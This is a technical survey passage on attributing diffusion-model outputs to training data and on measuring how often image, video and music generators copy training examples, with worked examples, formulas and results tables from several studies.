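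The test needs a control that removes random photographs, because retraining alone changes the pictures a model generates. When Wang and colleagues removed 500 random photographs, the new pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.79 to the originals. Removing 4,000 at random gave the same figure, so nearly all of that change came from retraining itself.

The test has no known maximum score. Finding the 500 photographs whose removal would change a picture most would require retraining the model without each possible set of 500. Researchers can therefore tell which of two methods found more influential photographs, but not how close either came to the largest possible change.

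### Predicting the effect of random removals

The second test produces the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the training data, each usually half of the full set. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its pictures to predict how well the model trained on it will do on the generated image. Then they measure each model's actual loss on the image and compare the predicted ranking of the models with the actual one.

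Suppose a training set has four photographs, and a method estimates how much each one helps a model generate an image of a lighthouse, giving 5 points to A, 3 to B, 1 to C and 0 to D. There are six ways to keep half of the photographs.

| Photographs kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
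| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.13 | 4 | 4 |
| A, D | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C | 4 | 4 | 0.11 | 2 | 4 |
| B, D | 3 | 5 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 6 | 0.16 | 6 | 0 |

The usual formula for rank correlation, with $n$ subsets and rank differences $d$, gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77$$

A value of 1 means the orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here B and C help more as a pair than their separate scores suggest, and adding scores can't account for that. The correlation also depends only on order, not on amounts, so multiplying every attribution score by 1,000 would leave it at 0.77.

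*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* applies this test with 64 random halves, training three models on each and averaging their losses to reduce the effect of random seeds. The same 192 models work for every generated picture and every attribution method. The rank correlations quoted earlier for D-TRAK came from this kind of test. The results below are for generated pictures, with cosine similarity as the visual baseline. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-2 is a 5,000-picture subset of it, and CelebA contains celebrities' faces.

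| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of raw pixels | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of CLIP descriptors | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| TRAK | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Patch comparison, without the model | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| D-TRAK | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

D-TRAK is several times better than visual similarity, but all of these correlations are low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so D-TRAK accounts for roughly 1% to 4% of the variation in rank. Some of the rest comes from randomness in training, which no attribution method could predict and which averaging over three models per half doesn't remove. Even so, a score that explains so little is weak evidence for a claim about any particular picture.

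The two kinds of test can also favour different methods. The same paper removed the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of 60 generated images and retrained. On both CIFAR-2 and CelebA, removing the pictures ranked highest by the patch comparison caused larger pixel changes than removing those ranked highest by D-TRAK, although D-TRAK had the better correlations. Removal tests only the highest-scoring pictures, while retraining on random halves tests the scores of the whole training set. Wang and colleagues chose removal because the linear datamodeling score assumes that individual scores can be added together, which theirs aren't designed for.

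### Fine-tuning on a known source

Neither test starts from a correct list of sources, because nobody has one. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, avoided this problem by adding a source themselves. They tuned Stable Diffusion, which was already trained, for a few minutes on a single photograph, such as one of a cat, with the caption "V* cat". This tied the made-up word V* to the photograph, called the exemplar. They then asked the model for the V* cat in other poses and places, or as a watercolour or a tattoo. Because they had tuned the model on the exemplar, they knew it had influenced these images.

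The researchers tuned more than 18,000 models this way, 6,930 on one object each and the rest on small sets of artworks in one style, and generated over four million images. To score an attribution method, they mixed the exemplars with a million pictures from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and counted how many exemplars the method ranked in its top ten.

At the time, the tests covered only visual descriptors. The best off-the-shelf descriptor found about 55% of the object exemplars and 23% of the style exemplars, against a chance rate of 0.001%. A descriptor built to detect copies did badly, since a tattoo of a cat may share few details with the exemplar photograph. General descriptors beat a specialised style descriptor at finding style exemplars. Training a small extra layer on pairs of exemplars and outputs improved the results, including on kinds of objects and artists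 that weren't in the training pairs.

This benchmark probably makes visual similarity look like a better guide to influence than it is. Wang and colleagues dropped object categories for which the tuned model didn't reproduce the exemplar faithfully, so the remaining exemplars tend to be visible in the outputs. They also converted similarities into percentages of influence using a calibration that gave the exemplars all of the credit, although, as they acknowledge, the original training images also have an influence. When they tuned a model on 1,000 unrelated photographs at once, benchmark results were less predictive of how well a descriptor found those photographs.

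### Unlearning the generated picture

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed an attribution method in which they change the model once, so that it gets worse at the generated picture, and then look for training photographs on which it has also got worse. Removing each training photograph in turn would take 118,287 changes to the model.

Simply raising the loss on the generated picture damages everything else the model can do. They therefore scale the change by the Fisher information $F$, an estimate of how much the training set as a whole depends on each weight. With $N$ training pictures and a step size $\alpha$, the new weights are

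$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\nabla \ell_{\text{output}}$$

and training picture $j$ gets the score $\ell_j(\theta') - \ell_j(\theta)$. For a small step, this is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla \ell_j^{\mathsf T} F^{-1} \nabla \ell_{\text{output}}$$

This is the influence function from earlier with $F$ in place of the Hessian and the two pictures swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the product because the matrix is symmetric, so unlearning the output is a reasonable substitute for unlearning the source. The method also measures the loss on each training picture by running the altered model on it, so that step doesn't rely on the straight-line approximation.

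Without the protection for other knowledge, removing the top 500 photographs raised the loss by no more than removing 500 at random. Changing only the weights that connect the words of the prompt to the image also improved the results. On 20 of the tuned models from the earlier benchmark, unlearning matched specially trained descriptors at finding objects and was clearly better at finding artists' styles.

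Serrà and colleagues refined the method. They continue training on the original data while raising the loss on the generated picture, and stop when the model is nearly as bad at that picture as an untrained network. They also use the same noise for every comparison and measure each rise relative to the size of the losses:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{after}} + \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

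A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.33, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Their method, MUCS, did better than earlier ones on three datasets. They note that unlearning an output doesn't establish that a training picture caused it. The evidence for MUCS is that its scores agree with the effects of removing training pictures.

### Fast Data Attribution

Attributing one generated picture by unlearning takes 2.28 hours on MSCOCO, while generating the picture takes about 21.5 seconds. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, point out that image services charge 5 to 10 cents a picture, so attribution could cost far more than the service earns from it. To reduce the cost, they run unlearning on a sample of pictures and train a small network to reproduce its rankings.

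They first improved the slow method by replacing its simplified Fisher information with the more accurate EK-FAC approximation described earlier, and called the result AbU+. They then generated 5,000 pictures from MSCOCO captions and used DINO, a general-purpose image descriptor, to shortlist the 10,000 most similar-looking training photographs for each. Ranking the shortlists with AbU+ took about 1,250 hours of processor time and gave 50 million examples to learn from.

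The small network turns a picture's DINO descriptor and its caption's CLIP descriptor into a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusts the network until the cosine similarity between a generated picture's list and a training photograph's list predicts the AbU+ rank. One time in ten, the training program uses a random photograph from outside the shortlist and gives it the worst rank, so that the network also learns to rank unrelated pictures low. After training, the operator computes the lists for all training photographs once. Attributing a new picture is then an ordinary similarity search and takes 19 milliseconds.

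Wang and colleagues repeated the removal test on the same 110 generated pictures. In this table, a lower CLIP similarity means the picture changed more.

| Method | Time per picture | Rise in loss, top 500 removed (thousandths) | Rise in loss, top 4,000 removed (thousandths) | CLIP similarity to original, top 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.785 |
| CLIP image similarity | 10 ms | 4.18 | 6.44 | 0.679 |
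| DINO image similarity | 12 ms | 4.76 | 8.06 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 3.8 min | 5.18 | 7.05 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 5.44 | 9.59 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.3 h | 5.57 | 9.78 | 0.636 |
| AbU+ | 2.3 h | 5.83 | 10.70 | 0.580 |
| Fast Data Attribution | 19 ms | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.605 |

Removing photographs at random already raises the loss by about 3.5, so the methods are compared by how much further they raise it. With 500 photographs removed, the fast method achieves 76% of the extra rise that AbU+ does, and plain DINO similarity achieves 54%. With 4,000 removed, the figures are 81% and 63%. The fast method's results are good for one that runs about 400,000 times faster than AbU+. It also needs only 354 megabytes of storage, while D-TRAK needs 30 gigabytes, which is more than the training photographs take up.

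The fast method's advantage over DINO is much smaller when measured by the regenerated pictures than by the model's loss. With 500 photographs removed, the average CLIP similarity is almost the same, at 0.737 for the fast method and 0.741 for DINO. Judged by the pictures, the extra training helps little until thousands of photographs are removed.

Limiting AbU+ to a shortlist of similar-looking photographs made no difference to the loss when 500 or 1,000 photographs were removed, but when 4,000 were removed, the rise in loss was 9.7 instead of 10.7. The shortlist apparently misses some influential photographs that don't look much like the output, and a network trained on shortlists has little chance of learning to find them.

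Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion and the 400 million pictures of LAION-400M. Ranking the examples for training and validation took about 15,000 hours of processor time, even though they ranked only 20,000 candidates for each generated picture. Repeatedly retraining such a large model was infeasible, so they tested only whether the fast method agreed with AbU+. Training the network consistently improved the agreement, but only versions that used the captions agreed well.

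For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, both methods picked training pictures full of owls, although the generated images contained none. The owl pictures may have shaped the model's response to those words, or AbU+ may give too much weight to captions in a model this large. Nobody can tell which without retraining, so the results call for caution. If AbU+ is wrong, the fast method would copy its mistake.

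### TIDE

Liu and colleagues built TIDE along similar lines, with their own method, TID, as the teacher. TIDE takes the generator's internal activations as input, so it needs no outside image descriptor. TID can score every picture in a training batch against every other, so TIDE learns from new comparisons throughout training instead of a fixed set of shortlists. The training puts most weight on getting the top of each ranking right.

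Their removal test takes less compute than retraining a separate model for each generated image. For each image in a set, they find the 2% of training pictures that the attribution method ranks highest. They remove all of these pictures together, retrain once, and regenerate every image. The drawback is that an image may change because of pictures removed for a different image. As a control, they remove the same number of training pictures at random.

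They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an image regenerated after removing the examples a method picked differs more from its original than one regenerated after random removals. A method no better than random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The figures below average four measures of image similarity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
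| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On the first two datasets, TIDE does far better than visual similarity and comes close to the slow methods, while taking milliseconds per picture. On MSCOCO, its lead over DINO is 0.017, less than the standard error of either result. When CLIP alone is used to measure how much the pictures changed, DINO scores 0.811, compared with 0.788 for TID and 0.748 for TIDE. Only the MSCOCO model generates pictures from written prompts, as commercial generators do. All the models were also small and made pictures at most 64 pixels wide, so the large gains on the other datasets may not carry over to a commercial product.

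### Dividing credit among contributors

A payment scheme would usually pay artists or agencies, who supply many pictures each. The Shapley value from the previous section can divide a total among them. Let $v(S)$ be the value of a model trained only on the work of a group $S$. With $n$ contributors, the share of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[\,v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\,\right]$$

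The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to one group. The formula averages this over all groups of the same size and then over all sizes.

Suppose a model trained on a photographer's work alone is worth 6, one trained on a painter's alone is worth 2, one trained on both is worth 10, and one trained on neither is worth nothing. The photographer's work adds 6 without the painter's and 8 with it, an average of 7. The painter's work adds 2 without the photographer's and 4 with it, an average of 3. If these averages are their shares, they add up to 10, the full value of the model. If each artist were instead paid the value that would be lost without their work, they would get 8 and 4, a total of 12, which is more than the model is worth.

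Lu and colleagues tested their shortcut, SurrogateSHAP, on 20 classes of small photographs, 258 Post-Impressionist artists and 100 fashion brands. For the artists, a group's value was the average attractiveness rating that an automatic scorer gave the model's pictures. SurrogateSHAP took 11 minutes to estimate one group's value, compared with 129 minutes for fine-tuning a model on that group's work. This saved about 1,400 hours across the 700 groups of artists they used.

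They then trained or fine-tuned models on random halves of the contributors and calculated the linear datamodeling score. For the artists, SurrogateSHAP scored 0.39 in the paper's table of results, though the text gives 0.44. CLIP similarity scored 0.06, and adding up TRAK's scores for each artist's pictures gave −0.05. Removing one artist at a time also predicted nothing, presumably because the other 257 made up for the loss. SurrogateSHAP's scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.80 across all the datasets and measures of value. Squared as before, these scores leave about 36% to 90% of the variation in rank unexplained.

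In one example, a model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals had learned a false link between a patient's sex and melanoma. SurrogateSHAP identified one hospital as the main cause, and the link almost disappeared in a model trained without that hospital's images. Retraining confirms the attribution here much more directly than a rank correlation could.

Paying artists by this method would be harder to justify. The artist test removed each artist's work only from the fine-tuning data, and Stable Diffusion's earlier training data very probably included many Post-Impressionist paintings. Each artist's share also depends on what counts as value. An artist whose harsh, dark paintings lowered the average attractiveness rating would get a negative share, even if users asked for that style every day.

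### Music and royalties

Serrà and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, suggest that attribution could help distribute royalties from generated music. They cite Choi and colleagues, who adapted attribution by unlearning to music on a large scale. But they write that such uses aren't widespread, because current methods perform poorly and generalise badly. Their own published retraining tests used small images, so good results there don't show that the same scores would work for songs.

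Liu and colleagues, most of whom also work at Sony, warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation. Wang and colleagues, some of them at Adobe, describe their fast method as a step towards making attribution feasible for a compensation scheme.

Setting royalties requires knowing how much each recording influenced a new song, but the fast methods only rank the recordings. The top recording might account for 40% of the influence or for 0.04%. When Wang and colleagues trained their network to predict the sizes of the AbU+ scores, it became almost useless at finding the top pictures, with an accuracy of 0.009 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The version trained on ranks scored 0.724. The linear datamodeling score can't check amounts either, because it also uses only the order.

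### Limits of retraining tests

Retraining a model without a set of examples measures their combined influence. If a model retrained without 500 photographs of buses can no longer draw a bus properly, those photographs mattered as a group. The test shows very little about any single photograph, because the result might have been the same if that one had stayed in the training data. It also doesn't show that the model copied any of them.

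Near-duplicates make this worse, because removing any one of them has almost no effect. If a training set contains 30 almost identical photographs of a lighthouse, a method that correctly estimated individual effects would leave all 30 in the set. The retrained model would still draw the lighthouse, so the method would fail the removal test. A simple similarity search would find all 30 and pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such group effects.

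Retraining also requires the training set, the training recipe and enough computing power. Someone who suspects that a company's model used their work normally has none of these, though a court may order the company to give access to the data. Even with Stable Diffusion's weights and the LAION collection publicly available, Wang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to retrain the model for each test.

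## How often image, video and music generators reproduce training examples

A photographer can test a company's model without retraining it by prompting it and checking whether the results look like her own pictures. Researchers do this on a larger scale, generating thousands or millions of items and searching the training data for matches. The share of copies they find depends heavily on which prompts they try and how similar an output must be to count as a copy.

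### How researchers detect copies

The simplest measure compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each picture. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and a pair counts as a copy at 0.15 or below. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02.

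Pixel distance misses copies in which the image has shifted. If a model reproduces a fine black-and-white chequerboard but shifts it by one square, every pixel flips and the distance is 1, the largest possible. Pixel distance also produces false matches, because any two photographs of a clear sky are close at every pixel. When Nasr and colleagues tried a strict limit of 0.05 on tiny photographs, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes.

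They therefore checked whether the nearest training picture was unusually close, by dividing its distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. One generated picture was 0.06 from its closest match, but many other training pictures were about as close, so its score is roughly 0.06/(0.5 × 0.06), or 2. Another was 0.07 from its closest match, while almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. An average of 0.2 gives it a score of 0.7. The second picture is the copy, even though its distance is larger. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) applies the same idea to generated melodies, using only the closest and second-closest training melodies.

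This test fails when a picture is heavily duplicated in the training set. If the set contains the same photograph 60 times, all 50 nearest pictures are that photograph, and the test rates a perfect copy as no more unusual than a picture of a blue sky. Image models reproduce heavily duplicated pictures most often, so the ratio works worst on the pictures they are most likely to copy.

Most recent studies of images compare descriptors instead, usually those from SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). Its network learns to give a picture and edited versions of it similar descriptors. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a training set, lists flips, large crops, colour changes and added watermarks among the edits after which SSCD can still recognise a copy.

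A pair counts as a copy if its cosine similarity is above a threshold, but researchers use different thresholds. SSCD's developers recommend 0.75, at which 90% of matches on their benchmark were correct. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses 0.7, and some well-known studies use 0.5 or 0.4.

Even a threshold of 0.75 may be too low for generated images. The benchmark has 50,000 test pictures, of which 10,000 are real copies. If SSCD finds 6,000 of these with 90% precision, it also wrongly flags about 670 of the other 40,000, or 1.7%. If only 50 of 50,000 generated images were copies, the same rates would give 30 correct matches and more than 800 false ones. False matches can also have high scores. *MONET* reports similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 between images that shared a template but contained completely different data and titles.

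For this reason, people usually check the highest-scoring pairs. They can recognise a shifted or recoloured copy that a formula would reject, but they see only the pairs it has shortlisted. They may also disagree about what counts as a copy. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) points out that the similarity required is subjective and depends partly on how varied the subject is, since two photographs of bananas, for example, will look alike even if neither is a copy.

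### Three early studies of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion became the standard model for these tests because its weights and training pictures were public. Somepalli and colleagues used version 1.4 to generate one image from the caption of each of 9,000 randomly chosen training pictures. About 170 of the images, or 1.9%, had a similarity above 0.5 to some training picture. None matched the picture whose caption had prompted it. Certain phrases seemed to trigger other training pictures. For example, when a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", a particular sofa from the training data appeared about 20% of the time.

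The true rate could be higher than 1.9% because Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data, and could not detect copies of the rest. It could also be lower, because a similarity score above 0.5 doesn't prove copying. When they tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its images scored up to about 0.65, but they found no exact copies among them. Captions from the training data may also trigger more copying than ordinary prompts do, although experienced users often write prompts with the same stock phrases.

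Nasr and colleagues looked for near-exact copies and chose the prompts most likely to produce them. They generated 175 million images, 500 from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures. A model that produces a new picture each time should give 500 different results, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its images were nearly identical to one another. To prevent matches based on plain backgrounds, they cut each image into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two images by their least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

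The researchers compared the flagged images with the training set and confirmed 94 copies by pixel distance. The paper reports that checking by eye raised the total to 109, although the "further 13" it mentions would make 107. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person.

They also tested Google's Imagen, a larger model, on its 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 copies. Of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, Imagen reproduced three, each of which appeared in the set only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual pictures. They then trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. The models generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 training pictures.

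*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a way to find memorized pictures with less computation. A diffusion model's first denoising step usually produces only a blur, but a memorized picture can appear almost complete. Webster ran this single step on the captions of 2 million heavily duplicated pictures, then did further tests on the captions for which it changed the noise most. A slightly slower version of the test, which looked for edges that recurred across attempts, took about 2,000 times less computation per caption than generating 500 finished images. Webster found about as many near-exact copies as Nasr and colleagues had.

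### Why the rates differ so much

These results give rates from about 2% down to a tiny fraction of 1%, because each divides a different count by a different total.

| Test | Calculation | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 170 of 9,000 images | 1.9% | Images from random training captions that resemble one of 12 million training pictures |
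| Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 109 of 350,000 captions | 0.03% | Heavily duplicated captions that repeatedly produce a near-copy |
| Nasr and colleagues, Imagen | 23 of 1,000 captions | 2.3% | The same, for only the most duplicated captions |
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,280 of 50,000 training pictures | 2.6% | Training pictures that appear at least once in a million images |

Stable Diffusion reproduced 109 different training pictures, each at least ten times in 500 attempts. Between 1,090 and 54,500 of the 175 million generated images were therefore copies, or 0.0006% to 0.03%. Dividing 109 by 175 million gives 0.00006%, which is too low because it counts each reproduced picture only once.

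Somepalli and colleagues found a copying rate for Stable Diffusion about 60 times the share of captions that Nasr and colleagues confirmed to produce copies, even though Nasr and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce them. The rates differ partly because a reused background can push an SSCD score above 0.5, while the tile test requires every part of the picture to match. The two groups also counted different things. If 20 of 1,000 images contain the same copied sofa, 2% of the images include copied material, but the model has reproduced only one sofa.

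Imagen's measured rate is about 70 times Stable Diffusion's, but this comparison isn't fair either. If all 109 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its 1,000 most duplicated captions, its rate for those captions would be 10.9%. In the test on unusual pictures, Imagen reproduced three of 500 and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000, which is better evidence that Imagen memorized more.

### Copied parts and altered templates

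Whole-image measures often miss a copied part, because the rest of the picture counts against the match. Suppose a model copies a showroom photograph exactly except for the carpet, which covers a fifth of the picture and differs by 0.4 at every pixel. The distance is

$$\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.4^2} \approx 0.18$$

which is above the limit of 0.15, so the picture counts as new.

Webster found many cases like this and called them template copies. Furniture and flooring shops often publish one photograph in dozens of versions that differ only in the colour of a carpet or the picture on a wall. The model learns the shared part and fills in the rest. To detect these copies, Webster searched the training set for the closest picture and masked out the region that varied before measuring the distance. This works only if the mask is small, since any two pictures will match if the mask covers enough of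 them.

Webster then tried the prompts on other models.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Exact copies of another caption's picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| RealisticVision (fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

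In Stable Diffusion 2, removing duplicates from the training data nearly eliminated exact copies but left about half of the template copies. Versions of a template differ enough to survive deduplication, so the part they share still appears many times. Simple filters may therefore make a model look much safer on tests for exact copying than on tests for partial copying.

The number of prompts that produce copies can also overstate the number of pictures copied. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 20 images from each of six prompts in one flooring company's product series, and the six sets were nearly identical. Ordinary prompts can produce template copies, even when they aren't captions from the training data. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found template copies among 11,400 images generated from such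 prompts, and traced several to their sources by searching the web and browsing shops' websites.

A generated picture sometimes combines objects from several sources, such as a car from one photograph and a tree from another, unrelated one. If the picture's descriptor were within 0.2 of each photograph's, the two photographs' descriptors could be at most 0.4 apart. But a useful descriptor puts unrelated photographs far apart, so the picture can't be close to both. Somepalli and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting each descriptor into pieces and using the best-matching piece. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) likewise reports that comparing regions detects copies much better than comparing whole images.

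SSCD handles some partial copies well. When Somepalli and colleagues tested it on pictures that shared exactly half their area with an original, it scored 99.9 out of 100 for ranking the right originals first. But when they cut out a single object or background, altered it and pasted it into another picture, the score fell to about 67. CLIP scored about 20 on the same test.

A recognisable character or person in a new scene is harder still to detect as a copy. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the image clearly showed him, but the nearest training pictures were all at a distance of more than 0.3, so it did not count as a copy. A cartoon character in a new pose would not count either. None of the rates above includes this kind of copying, although film studios' lawsuits against Midjourney are largely about it.

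### Current and fine-tuned image models

There is no public replication rate for the current image generators from OpenAI, Google or Midjourney. Outsiders can't search those companies' training sets, so they can't count matches. The closest figures are for Midjourney 4, but Webster chose prompts that had already made Stable Diffusion copy, and entered about 100 of them by hand while varying the number of denoising steps. Webster found 15 copies this way, which proves that Midjourney 4 could reproduce training pictures but is little evidence of how often its customers got them.

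Much of the research is still about old models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their method for preventing copies, described in *Broken Memories*, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* used the same version and Stable Diffusion 2.0, starting from 500 prompts that Webster had already identified as producing copies. Because the researchers chose prompts known to produce copies, a high copying rate on them can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

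The evidence is better for models trained further on relatively few images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on 10,000 images. Early in this training, its outputs were about as varied as the training images. By the end, the average similarity of 200 outputs to their nearest training images had doubled, and some outputs were clear copies.

Users often share small add-ons, called LoRAs, that teach a model a new style or character. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL, on Pokémon pictures and celebrity portraits. The average SSCD similarity between outputs and training pictures was between 0.74 and 0.93, at or above most thresholds for calling a single picture a copy. But these averages don't show what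 share of outputs were copies, and some experiments deliberately repeated 50 training pictures 50 times. Removing the duplicates lowered the averages to between 0.53 and 0.65. A LoRA from the internet may therefore copy far more than the model it modifies, but nobody knows how often a typical LoRA copies its training pictures.

### Video

A generated video can copy the appearance of a training clip, its movement, or both. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) gives the example of a model that receives only the first frame of a training video and reproduces the exact movement that followed.

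In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured copying of appearance and movement separately. For appearance, they compared every frame of a generated video with every frame of a training video, kept the highest SSCD similarity, and counted scores above 0.4 as copies. For movement, they calculated how each pixel shifts between frames and compared these patterns over three consecutive steps, with a threshold of 0.5. They ignored still scenes and simple camera pans because these look alike in many unrelated videos.

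Researchers prompted open models with the captions of the 500 most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a collection of 10 million stock clips. RaMViD, a small model that takes no prompts, generated 1,000 videos from noise.

| Model | Videos with a copied frame | Videos with copied movement |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
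| RaMViD | 45.0% | 23.8% |

These rates are for unusually risky prompts. The threshold of 0.4 is low, and two 16-frame videos give 256 pairs of frames, any one of which can produce a match. But the scores agreed well with human judgements of 1,000 ModelScope videos, so most of that model's matches are probably real. The movement scores agreed somewhat less well. ModelScope also reproduced still pictures from the training set of its underlying image model in 15.4% of videos made from prompts known to trigger copying. A search of only the video collection would have missed these.

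*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial video generators (Luma, Pika and Amazon's Nova Reel) and four open ones. It used 1,000 captions from a collection that most current video models train on and found generally weak memorization, although VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks. The test could not detect copies of any other videos a company trained on. No public study measures how often commercial video generators reproduce training examples in response to customers' ordinary requests.

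### Music

Few developers of music generators measure copying, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), and the published checks mostly found little or none. MusicGen's developers, however, found both exact and partial copies, according to *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024). For *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), researchers generated music from 5,566 prompts whose recordings appeared more than once in the training set. They listened to the 50 results closest to the training data and found no copies. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) also reports no copies in a test with 11,000 random training prompts.

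*YuE* (2025), which presents an open song generator, made copying more likely by giving the model the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio. The paper then compared 1,200 generated songs with training songs, using a detector built to recognise cover versions. Even the highest similarities were well below those of known covers. However, the detector compares melodies across entire songs, so it may miss a copied chorus in an otherwise new song.

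A newer study, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, suggests some of these checks could easily have missed copies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their company's generator, which produces individual instrument parts from audio examples instead of text. They generated 994 parts, used four detectors to find the closest training recordings, and listened to the 171 parts that at least one detector flagged. They confirmed 32 copies, or 3.2% of the total.

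In 31 of these, the training set contained a second entry for the recording that the user had supplied as an example. The copy could have come from the model's weights or directly from the example, and a listener can't tell which. That leaves one clear case (0.1%) in which the model copied a recording that the user hadn't supplied. The copying recurred in all eight repeat attempts with the same inputs, but in none of the eight attempts after the researchers removed the accompanying music.

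The company's detector found 29 of the 32 copies, but half of the parts it flagged were false alarms. CLAP, a general-purpose audio descriptor, found only one copy. *Stable Audio Open* and *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* used CLAP to identify repeated recordings. If the researchers also used it to choose the 50 outputs they listened to, they may have missed copies among the rest. Kim and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, since they judged the copies themselves and their own detector performed best. They left out drums, bass and vocals.

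Vocals matter for reproduction because lyrics are a very specific prompt. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes attacks that replaced lyrics with similar-sounding words, which got past the filters of commercial and open generators and made them reproduce memorized songs. In July 2026 a Munich court held, in a judgment that isn't final, that Suno's song-generation models had memorized and reproduced six works. Neither the attacks nor the ruling shows how often reproduction happens, and no rate is public for Suno's ordinary output.

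### What a count of copies can establish

The number of different copies researchers confirm is a minimum, because more searching can only raise it. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, added noise to images and removed it thousands of times, without any prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeatedly settled on memorized pictures, including some that rarely appear in normal use. The share of images above a similarity threshold isn't a minimum in the same way, because it can include false matches.

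Finding no copies gives only an upper limit on the copying rate, and a weak detector makes that limit much higher. If a fraction $p$ of outputs are copies, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 11,000 outputs and a perfect detector, finding none would suggest a rate below about 0.03%. If the detector finds only one copy in 32, as CLAP did, the limit rises to about 0.9%. Both limits apply only to prompts like the ones tested.

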